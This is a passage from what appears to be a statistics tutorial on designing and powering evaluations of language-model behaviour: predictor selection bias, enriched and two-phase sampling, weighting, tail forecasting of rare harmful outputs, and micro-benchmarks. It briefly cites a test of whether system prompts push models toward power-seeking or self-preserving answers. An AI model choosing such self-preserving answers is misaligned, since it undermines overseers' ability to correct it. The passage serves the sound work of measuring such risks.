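That recommendation seems right for a published result, because the smallest significant correlation can be calculated without assuming a true effect size. Readers get most of what they need from a sentence such as "Rho was 0.52, and only values above 0.45 could have been significant." The exaggeration ratio is more useful before a study, when the researcher has to assume an effect size anyway.

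A significant result from a small study is still evidence that some relation exists, because the test has a 5% false positive rate whatever its power. But it is weaker evidence than the same result from a large study. Suppose researchers test 100 predictors, 20 of which are related to the behaviour. With 80% power, they will detect 16 real relations and about 4 false ones. With 25% power, they will detect 5 real relations and still about 4 false ones, so nearly half of the detections will be wrong.

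### "This predictor did best, so it is the best"

A behaviour study often tries many predictors, such as several judge models, a probe on each layer of a network, or one probe with several cut-offs. The highest score reliably identifies the best predictor only if the true differences between predictors are large relative to the errors in their scores. Otherwise, the top predictor ranks first largely because chance error raised its score, which will probably fall on new data.

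If $k$ predictors are equally good and their errors are normal and independent, the best score exceeds the true value by an average of $c_k$ standard errors. The value of $c_k$ comes from order statistics and is 1.16 for 5 predictors, 1.54 for 10 and 2.16 for 40. Predictors tested on the same items have correlated errors, and an error correlation of $r$ multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The table shows the average best AUC when every predictor is useless (a true AUC of 0.5).

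| Predictors tried | 8 high-outcome cases of 100, independent errors | The same, errors correlated at 0.5 | 50 high-outcome cases of 100, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

A researcher who trains useless probes on 40 layers of a model and reports the best one could easily publish an AUC of 0.7. If the probes' errors were independent, at least one of the 40 would score significantly better than chance 64% of the time. Probes on neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, which makes such a false positive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

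Picking the predictor with the highest score is unreliable even when one predictor really is better. Suppose one of ten predictors has a true AUC of 0.80 and the other nine have 0.75, with errors correlated at 0.5. With 8 high-outcome cases, the best predictor will get the highest score only about one time in four. With 50 cases of each kind, it will do so about half the time. If a researcher must choose one, the top scorer is still the best guess available. But it is a mistake to report its score as an estimate of how well it will do, or to treat the others as inferior.

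The simplest remedy is to choose the predictor on one set of items and score only that predictor on another. The second score is free of selection bias as long as the researcher uses the held-out items once and keeps variants of a template on the same side of the split. When serious cases are rare, however, splitting the items makes the final score much less precise. Splitting the invented study in half leaves 4 high-outcome cases for the final score, with a standard error of about 0.14 at an AUC of 0.8.

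Correcting for multiple comparisons uses all the data and limits false detections, but it doesn't remove the inflation from the highest score. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 40 layers, this raises the AUC needed for significance in the invented study from 0.71 to about 0.85. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It tests the smallest P value against 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a P value misses its threshold. If the predictors are closely related, a permutation test is better still. The analyst shuffles the outcomes many times and records the highest of the 40 AUCs each time. The P value is the share of shuffles in which that AUC is at least as high as the highest AUC in the real data.

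Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences are significant, even in very large samples. In *evalci*, a paper that introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models form 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) were not significant. By a simple normal approximation, each of the three would have had a P value between 0.01 and 0.03 if it had been the only comparison, and so would have been significant without the correction.

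Chandrahas had no scores for single questions and had to reconstruct them from each model's overall accuracy, so the test could not pair the models' answers. Pairing would probably make more of the gaps significant, so three is best read as an upper limit. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The correction covers all 36 pairs because comparisons that a researcher makes but doesn't report still count, but a researcher who had chosen one pair in advance would not need it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

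Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data, deals with choices that no formula can count. In IatroBench, the correlation between safety training and the gap depends heavily on which models are included. GPT-5.2 returned some empty responses, mostly to physicians, and the scoring rules give an empty response the worst possible score. The gaps come from scores that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to every model, including itself. The published averages give these correlations for four analyses that a researcher could defend:

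| Analysis | Models | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out GPT-5.2, as preregistered | 5 | 0.10 |
| Include GPT-5.2, counting empty responses as the worst score | 6 | −0.09 |
| Include GPT-5.2 without its empty responses | 6 | 0.49 |
| Leave out GPT-5.2, and Opus because it scored itself | 4 | −0.80 |

None of these correlations is significant, but a researcher free to choose among them could have drawn three different conclusions. Gringras named the excluded model in advance, so readers know that the 0.10 wasn't chosen after the fact. Preregistration also lets readers see departures from the plan. Gringras discloses using pilot data that the plan had excluded. For another hypothesis, all six models pass a test in the published analysis, but five pass in the preregistered version.

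### What small studies are good for

Some evidence, such as grading by physicians, is too expensive to collect in bulk. Two physicians each graded 100 of IatroBench's 3,600 responses, using the same scoring rules as its primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.57 between the judge and the first physician, and 0.58 between the two physicians. One hundred responses are enough to support the claim that the judge applies these rules roughly as a physician does. They are much weaker evidence about whether it recognises severe omissions, because the physicians scored most responses 0 or 1.

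Even fewer labels can reveal a serious problem. The paper's main results come from Opus, which had scored only seven of those 100 responses. Its average omission score on the seven was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, since the physicians' version caps the score at 1 if a response offers a workable next step. Seven responses are too few to measure the difference precisely, but enough to show that readers shouldn't substitute Opus's scores for the physicians'.

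A small study can also detect a large effect. On a scenario about access to hormone therapy, GPT-5.2 returned an empty response in all ten runs with the physician's wording and in none of the ten with the patient's. If the wording made no difference, the probability of a split this extreme in either direction would be about 1 in 92,000, so twenty runs are enough to show that the wording made a difference in that scenario. They don't support a general claim about how GPT-5.2 responds to physicians, because in 11 of the 22 pairs it never returned an empty response to either wording. They also don't identify the cause, which may have been a limit on output length. A single verified transcript is enough to refute the claim that a model never shows a behaviour, but it provides almost no information about how often the behaviour occurs.

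In an exploratory study, missing a promising lead may be worse than following a false one, so a small sample and a loose threshold can be reasonable. The result is then a hypothesis to test on new data. Ulurmak and Kurban call all the results of their ten-model comparison descriptive and hypothesis-generating. Gringras likewise labels two follow-up tests of newer and older models as too small to be statistically reliable. Such labels are useful only if the abstract and conclusion are consistent with them. Keeman and Keeman describe their sample as sufficient for pilot-level tests, yet they present the findings as established in their abstract.

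An analyst can also pool small studies by averaging their correlations on Fisher's scale, weighting each by its number of items minus 3. Ten independent studies of 20 items each have nearly the same precision as one study of 173 items. If the true correlation is 0.3, each study alone has about a 25% chance of detecting it, but the pooled estimate would detect it about 98% of the time. Pooling works this well only if the studies measure the same behaviour in comparable ways and their estimates are published whether or not they were significant. If only the significant ones are published, the pooled correlation will be about 0.55 instead of 0.3, and adding more studies will make the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

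## Choosing which items to run

In the invented study, 700 of the 1,000 runs used scenarios where the behaviour never appeared. A researcher who can't add more runs may learn more from the same number by choosing which scenarios to run in full. But any choice that depends on the outcome or the predictor changes some of the statistics, so the researcher needs to know which ones and whether they can be corrected.

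### Enriching the sample with high-outcome cases

Having 50 high-outcome cases instead of 8 would roughly halve the standard error of the AUC. At a prevalence of 8%, the researcher would need about 625 scenarios on average to find 50 cases, or about 735 for a 90% chance of finding them. The researcher then keeps the 50 cases and draws 50 of the remaining scenarios at random. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It produces an enriched sample, in which high-outcome cases are more common than in the population.

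The AUC stays the same in expectation, because drawing at random within each group doesn't change how the predictor's scores are distributed there. Statistics that depend on the mix of the two groups do change:

| Statistic | Random sample | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 8% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's rho after the cut at one half | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Share of correct flags at the same threshold | 25% | 79% |

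The researcher can convert the last two back by putting the original prevalence into their formulas. This requires a record of how many scenarios it took to find the 50 cases, a number that papers with balanced data sets should always report.

Enrichment saves money only if a step other than screening is expensive. Screening 625 scenarios at ten runs each takes 6,250 runs, after which every outcome is known. If the predictor is a probe that costs almost nothing to apply, there is no reason to discard 525 of the scenarios, since keeping them lowers the standard error from 0.045 to 0.038 at an AUC of 0.8. If the predictor is a long forecast or an expert's rating, a smaller group makes sense, and four other scenarios per high-outcome case are enough to lower the standard error to 0.040.

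The AUC can also be biased if the draw within each group isn't random. To get a clean contrast, researchers often compare the high-outcome cases with scenarios where the behaviour never appeared and drop everything in between. Suppose the forecasts have an AUC of 0.85 against the 70 scenarios without the behaviour but only 0.64 against the 22 in the middle. The AUC over all 92 is the weighted average, 0.80. Dropping the middle group raises it to 0.85, although the forecasts haven't changed. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), a study of medical outcomes with several ordered levels, finds that oversampling the extreme levels is more efficient than random sampling for estimating an association, but it uses estimation methods that correct for the selection.

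Deliberately creating high-outcome cases causes a similar problem. A researcher who rewrites scenarios until the model misbehaves will get plenty of cases, but they may be unusually blatant and so easier for a probe or a judge to recognise. The AUC then measures performance on blatant cases, and reweighting cannot turn it into an AUC for ordinary ones.

### Finding cases with a cheap first pass

In a two-phase design, the researcher gives every item a quick, rough score, then uses the scores to choose which items to measure in full. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) works out the statistics of such designs for hospital data, where a clinician has to read each record to determine whether a patient has a condition. The rough score is a surrogate, such as a billing code for the condition, which is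 available for every patient but often wrong.

In their example, 10% of patients have the condition. The surrogate flags 40% of those patients (its sensitivity) and 5% of the others (a specificity of 95%). About 47% of flagged patients then have the condition, compared with 6.6% of the rest. If clinicians read 500 records, half of them flagged, they can expect to find 134 cases. They would have to read 1,340 randomly chosen records to expect that many. However, the surrogate has to screen about 2,900 patients to flag 250, because it flags only 8.5% of them.

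For rare outcomes, specificity matters more than sensitivity for filling the sample with cases, because even a small error rate among the many non-cases produces many false positives. Tan and Heagerty compared this surrogate with one that had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 66%. Both have an AUC of about 0.67, but if 8% of scenarios are high-outcome cases, as in the invented study, such cases would make up 41% of the scenarios flagged by the more specific surrogate and 15% of those flagged by the other.

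Language model judges can serve as surrogates when the final labels come from people. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for four kinds of harm, giving 5,000 judgements, and compared a GPT-5 grader with the human labels. People labelled the response harmful in about 3% of the judgements. The grader flagged 48% of these cases and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, so its error rates are close to those of the surrogate in the hospital example. If people checked 500 cases, half of them flagged by the grader, they could expect to find about 62 harmful ones, compared with 15 in a random sample of the same size.

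This is a large gain, but Tan and Heagerty point out that the cases a very specific surrogate finds may not be typical. In their search for spinal fractures in radiology reports, requiring two billing codes instead of one might have produced mostly chronic fractures and few acute ones. They suggest sampling from several tiers, such as patients with no codes, one code, or more than one. Similarly, a judge that recognises only explicit lies would fill a deception study with them. Sampling some transcripts from every range of the judge's scores reduces this problem.

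### Selecting on the predictor itself

Using the predictor under test to choose which items to run can bias its evaluation. For example, a team might read only the transcripts that its probe scores highest, then use those labels to evaluate the probe. In the invented study, the forecasts rank the 8 high-outcome scenarios 1, 3, 7, 12, 19, 28, 45 and 68. The table shows the results of running only some of the scenarios, chosen by forecast. The last two rows are for a much larger study with the same pattern.

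| Scenarios run | Share that are high-outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 8% | 0.80 |
| The 20 with the highest forecasts | 25% | 0.64 |
| The 20 highest and the 20 lowest | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| The 20 highest and a random 10 of the other 80 | 18% | 0.74 |
| The same 30, weighted | 8% | 0.80 |

Among the 20 highest forecasts, the AUC falls to 0.64 because the sample no longer contains the low-forecast cases, which are easy to rank below the high-outcome cases. Keeping both extremes raises the AUC because it removes the middle of the ranking, where most of the difficult comparisons are. It also raises rho from 0.28 to 0.40.

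This kind of selection is especially misleading in a comparison. Suppose a probe also has an AUC of 0.80, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the forecasts. Among the 20 scenarios with the highest forecasts, the probe would still have an AUC of about 0.80, against 0.64 for the forecasts. The researcher would conclude that the probe is much better, but the gap exists only because the researcher used the forecasts to choose the sample.

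Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias. Each item gets a weight $w$ equal to one divided by its probability of selection, so an item that had a one in eight chance of being run stands for eight items. In the fourth row, the 20 scenarios with the highest forecasts were certain to be run and have a weight of 1, while the random 10 have a weight of 8. The weights add up to 100, the original number of scenarios. For the AUC, each pair of a high-outcome case $i$ and another item $j$ counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

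$$\text{AUC}_w = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\, c_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the high-outcome case has the higher score, one half if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. The same weights correct the prevalence and the share of correct flags. They also correct a rank correlation if the analyst uses them to compute the ranks as well.

The correction has three requirements. First, the researcher must know the selection probabilities, which rules out picking scenarios because they look interesting. *Evaluating discriminatory accuracy of models using partial risk-scores in two-phase studies* (2017), which estimates AUCs from two-phase medical data, states this assumption. Second, selection must depend only on what was recorded in the first phase, as *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) specifies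 for its own design. Third, every item must have had some chance of selection. Weighting therefore can't correct the sample made up of both extremes, because the 60 scenarios in the middle had no chance of being run and no scenario in the sample can represent them.

### What unequal weights cost

Weighting removes bias at the expense of precision. If all items have the same variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, whereas the mean of $n$ equally weighted items has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

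$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For the 30 scenarios above, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to $20 + 10 \times 64 = 660$. The effective sample size is therefore $100^2 / 660$, or about 15, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 15 equally weighted scenarios.

The loss can be much worse among the high-outcome cases, which mostly determine the precision of an AUC. If the random 10 include one such case, the sample has five high-outcome cases with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 8, which together give about as much precision as 2.4 equally weighted cases. Two times out of three, the random 10 include none, and the weighted AUC is 0.94 because the sample has no high-outcome cases with low forecasts. If they include exactly one, the weighted AUC is between about 0.57 and 0.82, depending on which case it is. The weights are right on average over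 large samples, but here the estimate is very unstable.

Tan and Heagerty's simulations show the same cost. They estimated a true AUC of 0.88 at a prevalence of 5%, using either random samples or samples enriched with the more specific surrogate. From about 150 labels upwards, the weighted estimates from enriched samples were unbiased. But with half the sample flagged, they were only about as precise as estimates from random samples of the same size, and with three quarters flagged they were clearly less precise, which Tan and Heagerty attribute to extreme weights. Applying the effective sample size to the cases alone gives a rough explanation:

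| Share of the 500 labels from flagged records | Cases found | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 25 | 25 |
| Half | 82 | 21 |
| Three quarters | 115 | 11 |

The surrogate misses 60% of the true cases. The few missed cases that enter the sample have large weights, which cancel the benefit of the extra cases from flagged records. A surrogate for measuring an AUC should therefore miss few cases, even if it raises more false alarms.

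Training a classifier is different, because the extra cases are useful even if their proportions are wrong. In the same simulations, reaching an AUC of 0.85 took 3,000 labels when the sample was random, 1,500 when half of it was flagged, and 1,000 when three quarters was flagged. On the real radiology reports, classifiers trained on 250 labels had an average AUC of 0.86 with an enriched sample and 0.74 with a simulated random one. A team building a probe for a rare behaviour might therefore enrich its training data heavily and test the probe on a random or mildly enriched sample.

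In a behaviour study, a few runs of each scenario make a good first pass because they measure the outcome directly. Suppose 1,000 scenarios have true rates drawn from the Beta distribution used earlier to imitate the invented study. Running each scenario ten times would take 10,000 runs and find about 73 high-outcome cases. The researcher instead runs each scenario twice, then runs some of them eight more times. These are the roughly 160 scenarios where the behaviour has appeared and a random quarter of the rest.

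| Design | Total runs | Cases found | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenarios, ten runs each | 10,000 | 73 | 73 |
| Two runs each, then eight more for some | About 4,960 | 67 | 54 |
| 496 random scenarios, ten runs each | 4,960 | 36 | 36 |

For the same number of runs, the two-phase design increases the number of effective cases by about 50% compared with a random sample. It works because two runs miss only 12% of the high-outcome cases. Following up either half or an eighth of the other scenarios would give a smaller gain per run.

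This design can overstate the rates of single scenarios. A scenario with a true rate of 10% enters the follow-up group only if the behaviour appears in at least one of its first two runs, or if the scenario is in the random quarter. If it enters because the behaviour appeared, its rate over all ten runs will average 18.5%, since the first two include at least one occurrence. Weighting corrects averages over scenarios but not this individual rate, which should be estimated from the eight new runs alone.

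### Item sets written to cover severity levels

Researchers can write a fixed number of items for each level of severity instead of searching a random pool for serious cases. This stratified set ensures that the study tests every level and lets researchers compare levels. Its overall average depends on how many items they write for each level.

Trained annotators wrote the prompts in Hu and colleagues' corpus to cover four harm categories at four levels from safe to high. Hu and colleagues state that the corpus does not estimate how common harm is in natural traffic, so the overall figure of 11.3% harmful responses describes only this set of prompts. Estimating a rate for real users would require reweighting the results by how often users send prompts at each level. That estimate would still assume that the annotators' prompts resemble users' prompts at the same level.

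Although the prompts were balanced, 1,109 of the 1,250 responses were safe, 95 were at the low level, 39 at medium and only 7 at high. An AUC for predicting high-severity responses would have even fewer cases than the invented study, despite more than twelve times as many items. Prompt severity is also a weak predictor of response severity. About 13% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the safe ones led to a harmful response, so using prompt severity as the first pass of a two-phase design would barely raise the share of harmful responses in the sample.

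Without the safe prompts, the evaluation would have missed 32 of the 40 cases in which the response was more severe than the prompt. An evaluation meant to find where a behaviour comes from needs enough items in each stratum to detect it, including strata where researchers don't expect it.

Stratifying is most useful when outcomes differ greatly between strata and the researcher knows each stratum's true share of the population. The researcher needs weights only for claims about the whole population, and can compute an AUC or a correlation within a stratum without them if the items in it are a random draw.

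### Graded outcomes and tail extrapolation

If the pool contains no high-outcome cases, none of these designs can select any, but a finer measure of the outcome can still show which items come closest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. The share of ten runs in which the behaviour appears is a crude estimate of this probability. Computing the probability of a particular response from the model's token probabilities gives distinct values to queries that would otherwise tie at zero, for example 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

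Jones and colleagues use these values to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than they tested. They first transform each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. They assume that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

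The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by a constant factor. If the top query in 100 has a probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of about $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The line then predicts a highest probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

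The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies a straight line. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel by analogy with how language models' prediction errors fall during training. The choice is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theory and needs testing.

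For their main test, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all intended to elicit information about making or handling them. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base model of either was to give one particular harmful answer. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. Most forecasts were close enough to be useful, with 72% falling within one order of magnitude, but if the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average.

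Underestimates are the more serious error for safety, because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts were less accurate in the cases where developers would need them most. In a test of whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 for questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

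In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine why these forecasts fail and identify two assumptions behind them. The tail must stay close to a straight line far beyond the tested range, and the evaluation set must contain the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in deployment. Even when both assumptions hold, forecasts from ten scores tend to be somewhat too high, which fits the finding that only 34% were underestimates. Leaving out one of these kinds of query lowers the forecasts. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind makes up 0.32% of prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts will contain none about 87% of the time, and nothing in the set would then show that this kind is missing. A deployment of 891 prompts will contain at least one about 94% of the time.

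Jones and colleagues also found large errors with real users' chatbot prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Evaluation scores that fall on a straight line are therefore no evidence that the trend continues beyond the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the choice of evaluation set, and they tested it only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond that set, on queries from the same source.

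Calculating the elicitation probability of one fixed answer takes little compute, but most harmful responses could be worded in countless ways, which makes their probability harder to measure. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 or more responses to each of 10,000 queries, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would exceed a probability of one half. Sampling this much takes a lot of compute, and even 100 samples are too few to measure some of the lowest probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it responded to each request once at the least random setting.

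Their more efficient alternative is importance sampling, which applies the logic of an enriched sample to the runs of a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. If a few responses carry most of the weight, the effective sample size is small here too. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers lack for many leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for models that researchers can only query.

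*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that precise direct estimates for single events could serve as inputs to a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce the noise in the fitted line, but they wouldn't reveal a kind of query missing from the evaluation set.

In a study of whether a predictor tracks behaviour, a rank correlation can't use the pairs among the 70 scenarios with an observed rate of zero, because they are tied. Elicitation probabilities would also break these ties, although the order of very low rates may not matter to the researcher.

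### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Researchers sometimes replace a large benchmark with a small subset of its questions, called a micro-benchmark. Methods for choosing the subset use results from models already run on the full benchmark. Anchor Points groups questions that earlier models answered with similar patterns of confidence and keeps one from each group. tinyBenchmarks selects questions in a similar way, but uses a statistical model of each question's difficulty. Some earlier work suggested that as few as 10 questions could be enough.

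Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested this claim with results from several hundred models on four benchmarks. They used up to 300 of the models to select subsets of items, then tested whether the subsets ranked the remaining models correctly. They measured the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset ranks the better of two models first at least 80% of the time.

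With 10 questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most methods did much worse. On the older MMLU, the MDAD for 10 questions was 12.5 points with tinyBenchmarks and 20 with random sampling. But with about 250 or more questions from any of the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them had an MDAD of 2 points or less. Anchor Points, the best method at 10 questions, was the worst at 1,000, probably because many of its groups then contained a single question while others contained very many.

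An MDAD of 2 points is a weaker guarantee than a minimum detectable effect of 2 points. Under a normal approximation, the better model ranks first 80% of the time when the true difference is about 0.84 standard errors, but detecting a difference at the 5% level with 80% power requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting the same difference with that power therefore needs about 11 times as many questions as ranking the models correctly 80% of the time.

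The study also shows that a rank correlation can obscure how well a subset distinguishes between models. With 10 questions chosen by Anchor Points, Kendall's tau between the subset's ranking and the full ranking was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.43 on GPQA, although the MDAD was about 6 points on both. The models' accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so more pairs on GPQA were too close to separate. When Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of similar size on MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart, too close for any subset of 25 questions to rank reliably.

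A new behaviour study can rarely use these selection methods because it has no results from hundreds of earlier models. The methods are also designed to preserve average scores or model rankings, and a subset that does this well may still contain too few serious cases to test a predictor.

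## Planning a study by simulation

Each formula so far deals with one complication: ties, noisy outcomes, related items or a small number of high-outcome cases. A real study usually has all of them, and no formula covers the combination. A researcher can instead write a short program that generates artificial data with these features, analyses them with the method planned for the real study, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of artificial studies that detect the effect estimates the power.

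In 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, by Card and colleagues, brought this method to natural language processing and found that underpowered experiments were common in the field. Three data sets in GLUE, then a popular suite of language-understanding tests, were too small to detect the improvements that papers typically claimed. On one with 1,725 examples, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. In studies where people rated text, the most common design had three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between raters and items, that design had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

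### The procedure

The researcher starts by writing down the claim and the smallest effect that would matter. In the invented study, the claim is that the model's forecasts rank serious scenarios above the rest. Suppose the researcher decides that forecasts with an AUC below 0.7 would be too weak to use. The program also needs a distribution of true rates, here the earlier Beta distribution with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.8$. It then runs as follows:

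```
repeat 5,000 times:
    for each scenario:
        draw a true rate (similar rates within a template)
        draw how many of the K runs show the behaviour
        forecast = strength × normal score of the true rate + noise
    mark the scenarios that reach the cut-off as high-outcome cases
    record the number of high-outcome cases
    if there are none: record "not detected" and skip to the next repetition
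    compute the planned statistic, its P value and its interval
    record whether P ≤ 0.05 in the predicted direction
    record the width of the interval

power = share of repetitions with a detection
risk  = share of repetitions with fewer than five high-outcome cases
width = median width of the interval
```

A normal score is a rank converted to a position on the normal curve. Using normal scores stops a few extreme rates from dominating the forecasts. To find the predictor strength that corresponds to an AUC of 0.7, the researcher can simulate one study of 100,000 scenarios and adjust the strength until the AUC is 0.7. Reaching that AUC takes a stronger predictor when the labels come from only ten runs than when they are perfect.

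Repetitions without high-outcome cases must count as failures to detect, because leaving them out would overstate the power. The analysis step should use the code planned for the real data, including any resampling of templates. Setting the strength to zero tests that code, since about 5% of repetitions should then be significant in either direction. With 5,000 repetitions, a power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. *POWERGRAPH* (Mulay, Lane and Hennes, 2022) gives the usual number of repetitions as 200 to 1,000, for which the standard error would be 2.8 to 1.3 points.

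The simulation must also use as many runs per case as the real study. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending, corrects its first power analysis, which simulated one call per case although the study averaged two or three. The corrected power figures were roughly twice as high. With two calls per case, 12 matched sets of cases had 77% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but only 33% for a difference of 0.5.

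### Results for the invented study

The number of high-outcome cases varies randomly between samples. If the prevalence is 8%, then 9% of samples of 100 independent scenarios contain fewer than five such cases. The power to detect an AUC of 0.7 is about 27% with 4 cases and 61% with 12. The average power over the possible numbers of cases is 45%, almost the same as the 46% for exactly 8 cases. A researcher who looks only at average power would therefore miss the risk of drawing a sample with too few high-outcome cases to be of much use.

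| Scenarios | Chance of fewer than five high-outcome cases | The same, with ten variants per template | Power if the true AUC is 0.7 | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 29% | 45% | ±0.21 |
| 150 | 0.6% | 11% | 62% | ±0.17 |
| 230 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 80% | ±0.14 |

These figures come from the binomial distribution and the Hanley-McNeil formula, which are sufficient when scenarios are independent and the AUC refers to the measured labels. A correct simulation program should roughly reproduce them under those conditions. The template column assumes that high-outcome labels have a within-cluster correlation of 0.3 and that prevalence varies between templates according to a Beta distribution. High-outcome cases then tend to be concentrated in some templates and rare or absent in others, and about 3% of studies with ten templates would contain none. Power would also be lower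 than in the table if forecasts were similar within templates.

The researcher would need about 230 independent scenarios, or 2,300 runs, for 80% power. If that is too expensive, they could enrich the sample, look only for stronger effects, or call the study exploratory from the start.

The plan depends on the assumed prevalence. If the true prevalence is 5%, power with 230 scenarios falls to about 61%, so the researcher should rerun the program over a range of assumptions. Mulay and colleagues warn that the number of combinations can become enormous, since 11 values for each of eight quantities make over 200 million. But three plausible values each for prevalence, clustering and predictor strength make only 27 combinations, which a laptop can handle.

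### Where the assumptions come from

Card and colleagues based their assumptions on validation data or trends in earlier results, and used moderate defaults when they had neither. For a behaviour study, the best source is usually an earlier study that published its results for each item. Researchers can use those results to estimate the spread of true rates, the run-to-run noise and, as in Qiu's work on benchmarks, the similarity within clusters.

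A pilot is good for finding faulty scenarios and measuring costs but poor for estimating how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose a pilot of 25 scenarios contains 2 high-outcome cases. The observed prevalence is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 2% to 25%. A study that needs 18 high-outcome cases would have to run about 72 scenarios if the true prevalence is at the top of that interval and about 810 if it is at the bottom.

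A pilot gives even less information about the strength of the predictor. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial for psychologists, calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. It adds that a significant pilot result is especially misleading when it is the only reason for running the full study. This is one reason to plan for the smallest effect that matters, which doesn't depend on the pilot.

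Small pilots also tend to underestimate how much outcomes vary, which makes the planned study too small. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* simulated 10,000 pilots of each size, and this bias became negligible above about 50 participants. The estimates still varied considerably from one pilot to the next.

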